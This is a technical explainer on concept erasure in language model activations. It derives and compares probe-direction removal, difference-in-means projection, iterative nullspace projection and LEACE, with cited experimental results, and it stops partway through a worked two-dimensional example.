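# Baselines for evaluating concept erasure in language model activations

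## What is concept erasure, and what does a baseline tell us?

Concept erasure means editing a neural network's internal activations so that classifiers can no longer recover a chosen concept from them, such as the gender of the person a text describes. Researchers apply it mostly to language models. They compare each new method with a few simple methods, called baselines, that either delete one or a few directions from the activations or apply LEACE, a formula that removes everything a linear classifier could use to recover the concept.

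A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vector to compute an update, then adds the update to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream. In BERT-base, a small model from 2018 used in much of the erasure literature, the vector has 768 entries and passes through 12 layers.

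Grammatical number is a convenient example of a concept. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu et al., 2023) points out that language models choosing between sentences like "the kids walk the dog" and "the kids walks the dog" pick the correct one almost every time. The activations must therefore contain some information about whether the subject is singular or plural. To look for it, a researcher labels many sentences as singular or plural, records their activations $h$ at one layer, and trains a linear probe. The probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$ and predicts "plural" when the result is above zero. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activations, and most simple erasers delete directions of this kind.

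A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on BERT to predict coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on). The probes reached 92.34% accuracy, compared with 31.76% for always guessing the most common tag. Even a wide margin can mislead, because a probe may memorise which label goes with each word. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts that Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks for this reason. These tasks give each word type a random label and measure how well a probe learns those labels.

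### The two demands

An eraser has to make the concept unreadable, and it has to change everything else as little as possible.

Whether a concept can be read from activations depends on the classifier used. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) calls a set of vectors guarded against a class of classifiers when no classifier in that class predicts the concept better than always guessing the majority label. Linear guardedness is the case where the class contains all linear classifiers. Experimenters test for it by training a new probe on the edited activations, because the old probe can fail when only one direction has been removed. Whatever the new probe can still predict is leakage. The definition averages over a whole dataset, so, as Ravfogel and colleagues note, gender can be guarded across all professions and still be predictable among nurses.

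Losses beyond the target concept are called collateral damage. Some papers use the opposite term, surgicality. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) measures it by training probes for other concepts on the edited activations and checking that the probes still work.

Either demand is trivial to meet alone. Setting every activation to zero makes singular and plural sentences identical, along with all other sentences. Leaving the activations untouched does no damage and erases nothing. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) combines the demands in one objective:

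$$\max_f \; I(Z;X) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(Z;A) \le \epsilon, \qquad Z = f(X)$$

Here $X$ is the original activation, $Z$ the edited one and $A$ the concept. The mutual information $I$ measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. The paper also proves that under perfect erasure, $I(Z;X)$ cannot exceed $H(X|A)$, the uncertainty about the activation that remains once the concept is known. If the activation fully determines the concept, and singular and plural are equally common, this limit is one bit below the information in the original. Some loss is therefore unavoidable, and practical methods usually lose more. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found on all its benchmark datasets that stronger erasure made the activations less useful, because it often meant neutralising a large part of the space.

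Researchers disagree about whether near-zero information is the right target. Guerner and colleagues imagine a language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "goes" only in the singular. Each activation has two coordinates, one for number and one for the choice of verb. An eraser that sets the number coordinate to zero makes the correct edit, but one can still infer number from the verb coordinate, so the mutual information stays at its original 0.88 bits. Reaching zero requires erasing both coordinates. Guerner and colleagues conclude that the usual measure penalizes the correct edit, and they replace it with one that treats the two coordinates as statistically independent. Real data have a milder form of this problem because gender correlates with profession.

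Concept erasure differs from steering and unlearning. Steering also edits activations while the model runs, but it aims to add a concept or change its strength, and the concept may still be perfectly readable from the activations afterwards. Unlearning usually involves further training that changes the model's weights, which erasure does not change.

### Origins

Concept erasure comes from work on word embeddings, tables that assign one fixed vector to each word. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, showed that the vector arithmetic that completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen" also produces the analogy in their title. They computed the difference within each of ten word pairs, such as *she* and *he*, and used the main axis of those differences as a unit-length gender direction $g$. They then subtracted the component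 along $g$, $(w \cdot g)\,g$, from the vector $w$ of each word that should be gender-neutral, such as *nurse*, and rescaled the result to unit length. Their stated goals included both reducing the bias and keeping the associations that make the embedding useful.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) replied in *Lipstick on a Pig* that this kind of debiasing mostly hid the bias. The distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected gender, and gender could still be recovered from the edited vectors.

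*Null It Out* introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in response to that finding. INLP trains a probe, deletes the probe's direction, trains another on what is left, and repeats. After 35 rounds on a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, so the erasure worked only against linear classifiers.

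INLP also removes many dimensions. When Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, ran 20 rounds of it to erase part of speech from BERT's activations, it deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a probe still beat the majority guess. Their own method, least-squares concept erasure, needed to delete 17 dimensions. They proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation, and derived the smallest edit that makes the means equal. Later methods mostly try to remove what nonlinear classifiers can still find.

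### What erasure is for

The original motive for concept erasure was fairness. For example, a company that screens job applications may want a classifier that does not use gender, even though its input activations encode it. Belrose and colleagues tested this on BERT embeddings of short biographies, with a classifier that predicts the subject's profession. The classifier's success rate differed between men and women of the same profession, with a root-mean-square gap of 0.198 across professions. Erasing gender with LEACE cut the gap to 0.084 and lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier on the erased embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158.

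Interpretability researchers use erasure as a causal test of whether a model uses a piece of information. A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. Elazar and colleagues removed properties from BERT's activations just before the layer that predicts words, then measured the change in word prediction accuracy. Their probe identified where phrases start with 85.12% accuracy, against 59.25% for always guessing the majority class, yet erasing this information barely changed word prediction accuracy (94.00% before, 94.21% after). Erasing coarse part of speech reduced it from 94.12% to 61.92%. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removal.

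Such tests assume that a model without the concept is a meaningful comparison. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of model predictions, applies LEACE only to its disease-detection data, where a symptom can be absent. It calls erasure ill-defined for gender or occupation, where a change replaces one value with another. Grammatical number has the same problem, because an English present-tense verb with a subject has to take either the singular or plural form.

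A third use is to remove an unwanted trait or capability, such as toxicity, an example given by Avitan and colleagues. Belrose and colleagues reason that a model can use a concept only if its hidden states carry information about it. If no classifier can extract the concept, the rest of the network cannot either, provided the classifiers are powerful enough relative to the network. This condition is demanding for linear erasers, because the later layers of a transformer are nonlinear. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), LEACE removed a measure of spatial extent from the residual stream, but within one attention sub-layer a linear probe could read it almost as well as before. This result covers one quantity in a model that does not process language, but it shows that an erased concept can become linearly readable again.

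### Four reference points

A score for an eraser acquires meaning from what it stands next to. Four comparisons are in use, and they answer different questions.

Comparing an edited model with the unedited one shows the edit's total effect. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. That increase is the effect of the whole intervention. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) point out that when a steering edit combines several operations, a comparison with the unmodified model cannot establish which of them caused the change.

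A control intervention shows how much of the change any edit of similar size would have caused. The control usually deletes the same number of random directions. On LLaMA 7B this left the error at 0.69, so the damage in the erased model came from the particular directions that LEACE removed. Elazar and colleagues deleted 264 directions from BERT to erase coarse part of speech, which lowered word prediction accuracy to 61.92%. Deleting 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.65%. Their result for syntactic dependency labels is much weaker evidence, because INLP deleted 738 of 768 directions and accuracy fell almost as far with the random control (12.31%) as with erasure (7.05%).

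The same control works for leakage. Razdan and Balamurugan trained new probes for seven persona traits, such as sycophancy, in three models. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.893 before any edit (chance is 0.5). Removing one direction with LEACE lowered it to 0.663, while removing one random direction left it at 0.893. However, edits that remove the same number of directions can differ in size, because activations vary far more along some directions than others. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore matches its random erasures to the real ones in energy. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) adds a control that fits the eraser to shuffled labels, which keeps the fitting procedure but breaks the link to the concept.

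Comparison with a simple eraser shows whether a more elaborate method was necessary. To test whether INLP beat the older approach only by deleting more directions, Ravfogel and colleagues had each method remove ten. A linear classifier for gender then scored 80.7% after the removal of ten hand-picked directions and 54.4% after the removal of ten learned ones, so the choice of directions mattered, not just their number. Comparing erasers can also correct a conclusion about the model. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), an earlier linear method, raised LLaMA 7B's error to 3.24 bits per byte on the same part-of-speech task, which is worse than the 2.90 obtainable from word frequencies alone. The error after LEACE was 1.73. Belrose and colleagues attribute the difference between SAL and LEACE to collateral damage, and note that with SAL alone they would have overestimated how much the model depends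 on part of speech.

Newer methods sometimes include the baseline as a step. One variant of MANCE runs LEACE first and then applies nonlinear edits, so comparing its score with that of LEACE alone shows how much the nonlinear edits contribute.

The last comparison is with a model that never learned the concept, and it shows how close an eraser comes to the ideal. This comparison is rare because it requires removing the concept from the training data and training again. The nearest case in the early literature is a profession classifier that De-Arteaga and colleagues trained on biographies without names or pronouns. Its gender gap in a profession still correlated at 0.71 with the share of women in that profession. Ravfogel and colleagues left the biographies intact, applied INLP to a similar representation, and reduced the correlation from 0.896 to 0.425. INLP could reach a lower correlation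 than removing names and pronouns did because the edited biographies still contained many other clues to gender, which the classifier could learn. Removing grammatical number from the training data is hardly feasible, because almost every English sentence contains it.

A related but more practical baseline is a control model, which researchers train in the same way as the treated model except for the one change being tested. Researchers need one when a method changes training itself. For example, *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) ties a concept to a chosen direction during training so that users can suppress the concept later.

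## How are probe directions and difference-in-means directions fitted and removed?

To remove either a probe direction or a difference-in-means direction, a researcher collects labelled activations, computes one direction from them, and subtracts each activation's component along that direction. The two methods differ only in the formula for the direction, which determines whether a new probe can still detect the concept afterwards.

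### Collecting labelled activations

The researcher first chooses a layer and a token position. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how LLaMA-2, a family of language models from Meta, represents the truth of simple statements. They chose the layer and position by patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. They saved the activations from a prompt ending in a true statement, "The city of Toronto is in Canada". They then ran the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", swapped in one saved activation at a time, and measured how far the model's answer moved from FALSE to TRUE. The swaps that mattered were at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and where the activations already encode the answer. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they chose layer 15 at the full stop, where the activation appears to summarise the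 whole statement.

Other concepts require other token positions. For the gender of a biography's subject, Ravfogel and colleagues took activations from BERT's last layer, at a special token that represents the whole text. Part of speech is a property of individual words, so each word provides an example.

The examples with and without the concept should be equally common and otherwise alike. Marks and Tegmark made false statements about cities by drawing each wrong country as often as it appeared in the true statements, so a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be false than any other. The correlation between gender and profession is harder to remove from the data, so Ravfogel and colleagues trained each of their probes on biographies from a single, randomly chosen profession.

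The researcher then sets some examples aside for testing, and computes the mean activation $\mu$ of the rest.

### The probe direction

The usual probe is a logistic regression. Write $y_i = 1$ if sentence $i$ is plural and $y_i = -1$ if it is singular. The fit minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

over the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. The first term is large when the probe gives confident wrong answers. The second is a regularisation penalty, which keeps the weights small, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Dividing $w$ by its length gives a unit vector $u$, and the edit is

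$$x' = x - u\,u^\top(x-\mu).$$

$u^\top(x-\mu)$ measures how far the activation lies from the mean along $u$. The edit moves the activation back to the mean along that direction without changing it in any perpendicular direction, so the old probe gives every sentence the same score.

Many papers leave out $\mu$. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), for example, subtracts $(x\cdot u)\,u$, which sets the component along $u$ to zero instead of to its average. The two versions differ by a constant vector, so a new probe can recover the concept equally well from either. But they can affect the rest of the model very differently. Projecting to the mean moves activations by an average squared distance equal to the variance of $u\cdot x$, and projecting to zero adds $(u\cdot\mu)^2$ to that. If singular and plural activations differ by 2 along $u$ but all have components near 30, projecting to zero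 moves each activation about 30 units to remove that difference.

Belrose and colleagues prove in *LEACE* that setting the removed component to its mean minimizes the mean squared change to the activations. SAL, an earlier linear method, has no such mean term and ignores correlations between coordinates. Either difference could partly explain why SAL damaged LLaMA 7B much more than LEACE did.

### The difference-in-means direction

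Difference-in-means needs no optimisation. The direction is

$$\delta = E[X\mid Z=1]-E[X\mid Z=0],$$

where $Z$ is 1 for plural and 0 for singular. With $d = \delta/\lVert\delta\rVert$, the edit is again $x' = x - d\,d^\top(x-\mu)$. Before the edit the class means differ by $\delta$. Afterwards they differ by $\delta - d\,d^\top\delta = 0$. Equal class means are exactly the condition for linear guardedness, so for a two-class concept one projection is enough. Marks and Tegmark note that $\delta$ is also the only single direction whose removal has this effect.

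Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues introduced difference-in-means erasure under the name Mean Projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022). A concept with $k$ classes needs up to $k-1$ directions. For example, to erase the distinction between masculine, feminine and neutral words, they removed the direction from the neutral mean to the masculine mean and the direction from the neutral mean to the feminine mean.

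The guarantee holds only for the examples used in fitting, since the class means of new examples will differ slightly. It also covers convex losses, such as the logistic loss above, but not accuracy. Suppose that after erasure, nine singular sentences sit at $-1$ along some other direction and one sits at $9$, while ten plural sentences all sit at $0$. Both classes have mean zero, so logistic regression does no better than a constant guess. Yet a threshold at $-0.5$ classifies 19 of the 20 sentences correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores above a random example without it. In this example, using the position as the score gives an AUROC of 0.9.

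Because outliers can distort a mean, Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed replacing it with the Tukey median, a version of the median for many dimensions. They proved that this choice is close to the best possible in the worst case. However, the Tukey median takes so much computation in high dimensions that they tested only the means, which they recommend in practice.

### Why a probe finds a different direction

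A good probe has to allow for how activations vary among sentences with the same label. Let the matrix $W$ be the covariance of the activations within each class, and assume that both classes are normally distributed with the same $W$. Writing out the two densities and taking the logarithm of their ratio gives

$$\log\frac{P(Z=1\mid x)}{P(Z=0\mid x)} = \delta^\top W^{-1}x + \text{constant}.$$

The terms quadratic in $x$ cancel because the classes share $W$. The best linear probe therefore points along $W^{-1}\delta$, and Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds this direction given unlimited data.

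The vectors $W^{-1}\delta$ and $\delta$ point in the same direction when activations vary equally in all directions, and otherwise only in special cases. Suppose plural sentences are shifted from singular ones along an axis that partly overlaps with the axis for sentence length. Length then adds noise to scores computed along $\delta$. Tilting the probe's weights until length no longer affects the score improves the probe, even though the weights no longer point along $\delta$.

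Deleting the tilted direction leaves part of the difference in place. The class means now differ by

$$\delta - u\,(u\cdot\delta),$$

a vector of length $\lVert\delta\rVert\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $u$ and $\delta$. Unless that angle is zero, a new probe has something to find. How well it predicts depends on how much the activations vary along the remaining directions. In the experiments that Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, reports, a refitted probe regained its original accuracy every time.

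Marks and Tegmark use both directions in what they call mass-mean probing. They estimate the direction that represents the concept with $\delta$, and classify new examples from the same distribution with $W^{-1}\delta$. They use $\delta$ to classify examples from a different distribution, where $W$ may not apply.

They then tested which direction affects the model more by adding each one to the activations of false statements. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treated false statements just like true ones. With directions fitted on statements about cities and tested on Spanish vocabulary, logistic regression scored 0.13 in the 13-billion-parameter model and difference-in-means scored 0.77. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal (0.55 for logistic regression and 0.58 for difference-in-means), and logistic regression did better at making true statements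 look false (0.99 against 0.89).

The experiment favours difference-in-means slightly, because the two edits differ in size. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it moved its own probe's output from the value for the average false statement to the value for the average true one. This gives a step of length $\lVert\delta\rVert$ for difference-in-means and a shorter step, $\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\theta$, for logistic regression. Some of logistic regression's disadvantage in the smaller model may come from this shorter step.

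### Iterative nullspace projection

INLP deals with the leftover difference by fitting more probes. For a concept with two classes it works as follows:

1. Start with the projection $P = I$, which changes nothing.
2. Train a linear classifier on the projected activations $Px$ and scale its weights to a unit vector $u$.
3. Replace $P$ with $P(I-uu^\top)$, which also deletes $u$.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the new classifier does no better than always guessing the majority class.

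Ravfogel and colleagues prove that each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Multiplying many projections accumulates rounding errors, so their code stores the removed directions, recomputes $P$ from all of them each round, and applies it to the original activations.

Researchers apply the stopping rule in different ways. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) continues until the classifiers consistently score at the majority baseline. Ravfogel and colleagues set the number of rounds in advance, which can result in too few rounds or more than necessary.

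Each round removes one dimension for a two-class concept. With more classes, a round can remove as many dimensions as the classifier has weight vectors. Belrose and colleagues, working with 18 part-of-speech tags, deleted 360 dimensions in 20 rounds. For gender in the BERT biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues ran 300 rounds, enough to delete 300 of 768 dimensions.

They took the large number of rounds as evidence that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, but later work suggests that the algorithm is the reason. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) analysed the version of INLP that uses linear regression and proved that the best direction to delete is the covariance between activations and label, which for two classes is proportional to $\delta$. The first round of INLP generally deletes a different direction, so INLP may remove more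 dimensions than necessary.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues found the same in practice. On the word vectors from the original INLP experiments, one mean projection was as effective as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. They attribute this to INLP's classifier, a support vector machine, which maximizes the gap between two classes. That gap depends on the outermost points of each class, so the resulting direction may not reflect where most of the points lie.

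INLP scored better than the mean projection on some measures. For example, its word vectors correlated more strongly with human judgements of word similarity (0.489, against 0.373 for the mean projection). But Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by adding random projections after the mean projection, so the extra INLP rounds seem to have helped for reasons unrelated to gender.

INLP can also remove a useful feature instead of the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that this happens when the classifier predicts the concept entirely from a correlated feature that the main task needs. The first round then leaves the concept's own features untouched and completely removes the correlated feature, which later rounds cannot restore.

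### Is the difference-in-means direction the right one to edit?

EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, gives a theoretical argument for editing along $\delta$ when the labels do not quite match the concept the model uses. For example, a researcher might label statements as true or false when the model represents whether people commonly believe them. EleutherAI assumes that the model's unknown readout of this concept is linear, $\eta(x)=\beta\cdot x+\alpha$, and that it predicts the researcher's labels with lower loss than a constant guess. The loss must be convex and must not increase as the score moves towards the correct label, and the logistic loss meets both conditions.

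These assumptions imply that $\beta\cdot\delta>0$. If instead $\beta\cdot\delta\le 0$, the average readout for true statements is no higher than for false ones. Replacing every readout with the average for its class cannot increase a convex loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average cannot increase it either, because the averages were equal or in the wrong order. A constant guess would then do at least as well as the readout, which contradicts the assumptions.

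Adding a multiple $a>0$ of a unit vector $v$ to the activation changes the readout by $a\,\beta\cdot v$. If $v$ points along $\delta$, this change is positive for every readout that satisfies the assumptions. For any other direction, some permitted $\beta$ makes the change negative, the opposite of the intended effect, so $\delta$ is the best choice in the worst case.

The guarantee covers the sign of the change but not its size. An edit along $\delta$ may barely change the output of a readout that does only slightly better than a constant guess, even though such a readout satisfies the assumptions. The proof also applies only to edits that add a vector. Deleting $\delta$ equalises the means of true and false statements, but commonly believed and commonly disbelieved statements can still have different means, so the model's own concept may remain linearly readable.

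The main objection to $\delta$ is that it includes the effect of every property that correlates with the label. Suppose 70% of the plural sentences in a dataset are questions, compared with 50% of the singular ones. Suppose also that being a question shifts an activation by a vector $c$, and that this shift adds to the effect of number. Then $\delta$ contains $0.2\,c$ along with the effect of number, and deleting $\delta$ removes some information about questions. A logistic probe can have the same fault, since it uses any correlated property that helps it predict the label.

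Marks and Tegmark computed a difference-in-means direction from text unrelated to facts, where the last token was either the model's most likely choice or its 100th most likely. When added in the 13-billion-parameter model, this direction scored 0.70 at making false statements about Spanish vocabulary look true, almost as high as the direction fitted on statements about cities. They suggest this happened because true statements in the vocabulary set were also much more probable (correlation 0.95).

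Better-balanced data can reduce the problem. When Marks and Tegmark added negated statements to the city data, "Paris" and "France" appeared together in false statements as well as true ones, and the score in the same model rose from 0.77 to 0.85. But when they made a similar change to the number data, adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones, the score fell from 0.71 to 0.26. They had no explanation for the drop.

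Whether an edit should also affect a correlated property depends on the edit's purpose. In EleutherAI's example, imperfect labels can influence the model only because truth correlates with common belief. When an eraser must keep other concepts readable, the same kind of correlation means that erasing one concept also damages those correlated with it.

### Choices that can weaken a baseline

A new eraser can look better than it is if its competitor was fitted badly. Five choices matter most:

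- **Layer.** The layer where a probe works best may be the wrong place to erase. Jiang found that the layer where a variable was easiest to read was never the layer where deleting it did the most damage, in any of the pretrained models studied. Later layers can also rebuild what an edit removed. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* reports that in Pythia-70M, a small language model, the memorisation signal fell from 0.643 to 0.161 at the edited layer and partly recovered two layers later. To edit several layers, Belrose and colleagues fit each eraser on activations that already reflect the earlier edits, because erasers fitted separately on the original model may miss part of the concept.
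- **Token position.** Marks and Tegmark found that at the last word of a statement, instead of the full stop, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected which word it was. Statements ending in "China" formed a cluster regardless of their truth. An edit at one position also leaves copies of the concept at other positions.
- **Regularisation.** With a very large $\lambda$ the weights stay near zero, where the loss falls fastest along $\delta$, so the probe direction approaches difference-in-means. With no penalty and perfectly separable classes, logistic regression approaches the direction with the widest gap, which depends on only a few activations. "The probe direction" can therefore mean quite different vectors. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compares several kinds of probe using scikit-learn, a Python library whose logistic regression applies a penalty by default.
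- **Number of labels.** An estimate of $\delta$ from few examples is mostly noise. Suppose activations have 768 dimensions with a variance of 1 in each, and the true $\delta$ has length 2. With 100 examples per class, the typical error has length $\sqrt{768\times 2/100}\approx 3.9$, nearly twice the length of $\delta$ itself. With 10,000 per class it shrinks to about 0.4. Real datasets range widely: Marks and Tegmark fitted some directions on about 1,600 statements, and Ravfogel and colleagues had 255,710 biographies for training.
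- **Number of directions.** Deleting one direction cannot generally erase a concept with 18 classes, whose means can differ along 17. A method that removes many directions also has an advantage over a single probe direction that may have nothing to do with how it chooses them. Running INLP for the same number of directions gives a fairer comparison, and for a two-class concept difference-in-means shows whether one direction would have been enough.

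## How does LEACE remove everything a linear probe can read?

LEACE gives every class the same mean activation, so a linear probe has nothing to use. It does this with the smallest possible affine edit (one that multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector). For a two-class concept, it deletes the same direction as difference-in-means removal, then fills in the deleted component with the best linear estimate from the rest of the activation.

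### The guardedness theorem

Let $X$ be an activation and $Z$ its label. For a concept with $k$ classes, $Z$ is a list of $k$ entries, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The cross-covariance $\Sigma_{XZ}=\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)$ is a matrix with one column per class. An entry in column $j$ is positive if that coordinate of the activation tends to be higher in class $j$ than elsewhere. Belrose and colleagues proved that the following statements are equivalent when every class occurs in the data:

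- No linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.
- Every class has the same mean activation.
- The cross-covariance $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is zero.

The last two are equivalent because, as EleutherAI shows, column $j$ of the cross-covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z_j)=P(Z_j=1)\,\big(E[X\mid Z_j=1]-E[X]\big).$$

This is zero exactly when the mean of class $j$ equals the overall mean.

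If all classes have the same mean $\mu$, no linear predictor $Ax+b$ can achieve a lower convex loss than the best constant guess. As in the earlier argument for editing along $\delta$, replacing the predictor's outputs within each class by their average cannot increase the loss. With equal means, that average is $A\mu+b$ in every class, which is a constant guess.

For the other direction, suppose the cross-covariance is not zero, and start a logistic probe at the best constant guess. Its weights are zero, and it assigns every sentence the same probability $p$ of being plural. The gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights is

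$$E[(p-Z)X]=-\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z),$$

so a small step along the covariance lowers the loss and the probe beats the constant guess. With several classes, the same argument applies to each class against the rest.

EleutherAI's documentation for the official code, *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, demonstrates the result on 2,048 synthetic examples. Logistic regression learns at least one weight larger than 0.1 in absolute value before erasure, and only weights smaller than 0.0001 in absolute value after it.

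The theorem does not cover nonlinear probes. Classes with equal means can still differ in how their activations spread, so Avitan and colleagues also test a version of LEACE that adds a step to match covariances.

### Deriving the eraser

Many edits make the class means equal. LEACE chooses the affine edit that changes the activations least:

$$\min_{A,\,b}\;E\lVert AX+b-X\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(AX+b,Z)=0.$$

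The solution is

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW(x-\mu).$$

Here $W=(\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}$ is the whitening matrix, computed from the covariance $\Sigma$ of all the activations. (The previous section used $W$ for the covariance within each class, which is $C$ from here on.) The symbol $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which acts as an ordinary inverse but ignores directions in which the activations do not vary. $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, the whitened cross-covariance. In words, the eraser does the following:

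1. Subtract the mean $\mu$ from the activation.
2. Multiply by $W$. This rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated.
3. Apply $P$, which keeps only the component that covaries with the label.
4. Multiply by $W^{+}$ to undo the whitening, and subtract the result from the original activation.

No affine edit that satisfies the constraint $A\Sigma_{XZ}=0$ is smaller than LEACE's. The constraint requires $A$ to send every column of the cross-covariance to zero, so the edited activation cannot depend on $P\tilde x$, where $\tilde x=W(x-\mu)$ is the whitened activation. It has to be computed from $(I-P)\tilde x$, and the smallest edit is the best linear estimate of $x$ from that part. Whitened components in perpendicular directions are uncorrelated, so $(I-P)\tilde x$ gives no linear information about $P\tilde x$. The best estimate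 therefore sets $P\tilde x$ to its mean, which is zero, and undoing the whitening gives the formula above.

This estimate is the best for each coordinate separately, so LEACE remains optimal even if the measure of change weights some coordinates more than others.

For a two-class concept the formula becomes simpler. *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough* (2026) gives it in the form

$$r(x)=x-\delta\,q^\top(x-\mu),\qquad q=\frac{\Sigma^{+}\delta}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{+}\delta},$$

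where $\delta$ is the difference between the class means. The number $q^\top(x-\mu)$ determines how much of $\delta$ to subtract.

The vector $q$ points in the same direction as the best linear probe, $C^{-1}\delta$. If a fraction $p$ of the examples are plural, then $\Sigma=C+p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^\top$. Multiplying $C^{-1}\delta$ by $\Sigma$ gives a multiple of $\delta$, so $C^{-1}\delta$ is a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. So LEACE measures along the probe direction and subtracts along the difference-in-means direction. The two simpler erasers each use a single direction for both.

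*Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough* also proves that the LEACE matrix sends only multiples of $\delta$ to zero, whatever the covariance. The same is true of difference-in-means removal, and of SAL when it is centred and removes exactly one direction. All three therefore preserve the same information about the original activation, and an unregularised probe can do equally well after any of them. If a paper reports different leakage for LEACE and difference-in-means on a two-class concept, the likely causes are regularisation in the new probe or differences in how the erasers were fitted. The methods differ in where they put the edited activations, which matters because the later layers learned to process the original ones.

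### Oracle LEACE

LEACE has to work out from the activation how much of $\delta$ to subtract. If the true label is available when the edit takes place, an even smaller edit suffices. EleutherAI derived it under the name oracle LEACE:

$$x'=x+\Sigma_{XZ}\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}\,(E[Z]-z).$$

The edit uses a regression that predicts the activation from the label, the reverse of what a probe does. It subtracts the prediction and adds back the overall mean. For two classes, such as singular and plural, this reduces to $x'=x-(z-p)\,\delta$, where $z$ is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, $p$ is the fraction of plural examples, and $\delta$ is the plural mean minus the singular mean. When the two classes are equally common, every plural activation moves by $-\delta/2$ and every singular one by $+\delta/2$.

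EleutherAI proved, one coordinate at a time, that LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change of any edit, linear or nonlinear, that reduces the cross-covariance between activations and labels to zero. This change is $p(1-p)\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, so an eraser that changes the same activations by less has not made the class means equal and does not achieve linear guardedness.

Comparing the formulas shows what the label is worth. Oracle LEACE subtracts $(z-p)\,\delta$, and LEACE replaces $z-p$ with the estimate $q^\top(x-\mu)$. The mean squared change under LEACE is

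$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{+}\delta}=\frac{p(1-p)\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{R^2},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the label's variance that a linear regression on the activations explains. When the activations predict the label almost perfectly, LEACE costs little more than the oracle. When they predict it poorly, LEACE costs many times as much, though both amounts may be small.

A serious drawback of oracle LEACE is that its edit depends on the label, so it can write label information into the activation. Suppose an activation has one coordinate, which is 1 for 75% of plural sentences and 25% of singular ones, and 0 otherwise. Before the edit, the best possible classifier is right 75% of the time. The class means differ by 0.5, so oracle LEACE subtracts 0.25 from plural activations and adds 0.25 to singular ones. Plural activations become −0.25 or 0.75, and singular ones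 become 0.25 or 1.25. Both classes now have mean 0.5, but a nonlinear classifier can identify the class every time. Ordinary LEACE would set the coordinate to 0.5 for every sentence.

EleutherAI saw this effect in preliminary experiments, where neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE cannot add information because it computes the edited activation from the original one alone. EleutherAI therefore recommends the oracle version mainly for frozen, pretrained models, which cannot learn to use the information it adds. The oracle version also needs labels, which rules it out for many practical uses. For example, a company could not use it to hide gender from a hiring classifier without knowing each applicant's gender.

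### A worked example

Suppose activations have two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Singular and plural sentences are equally common and normally distributed, with means $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$. Then $\mu=(0,0)$ and $\delta=(2,0)$. The covariance within each class and the overall covariance are

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=C+\tfrac14\,\delta\delta^\top=\begin{pmatrix}2&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

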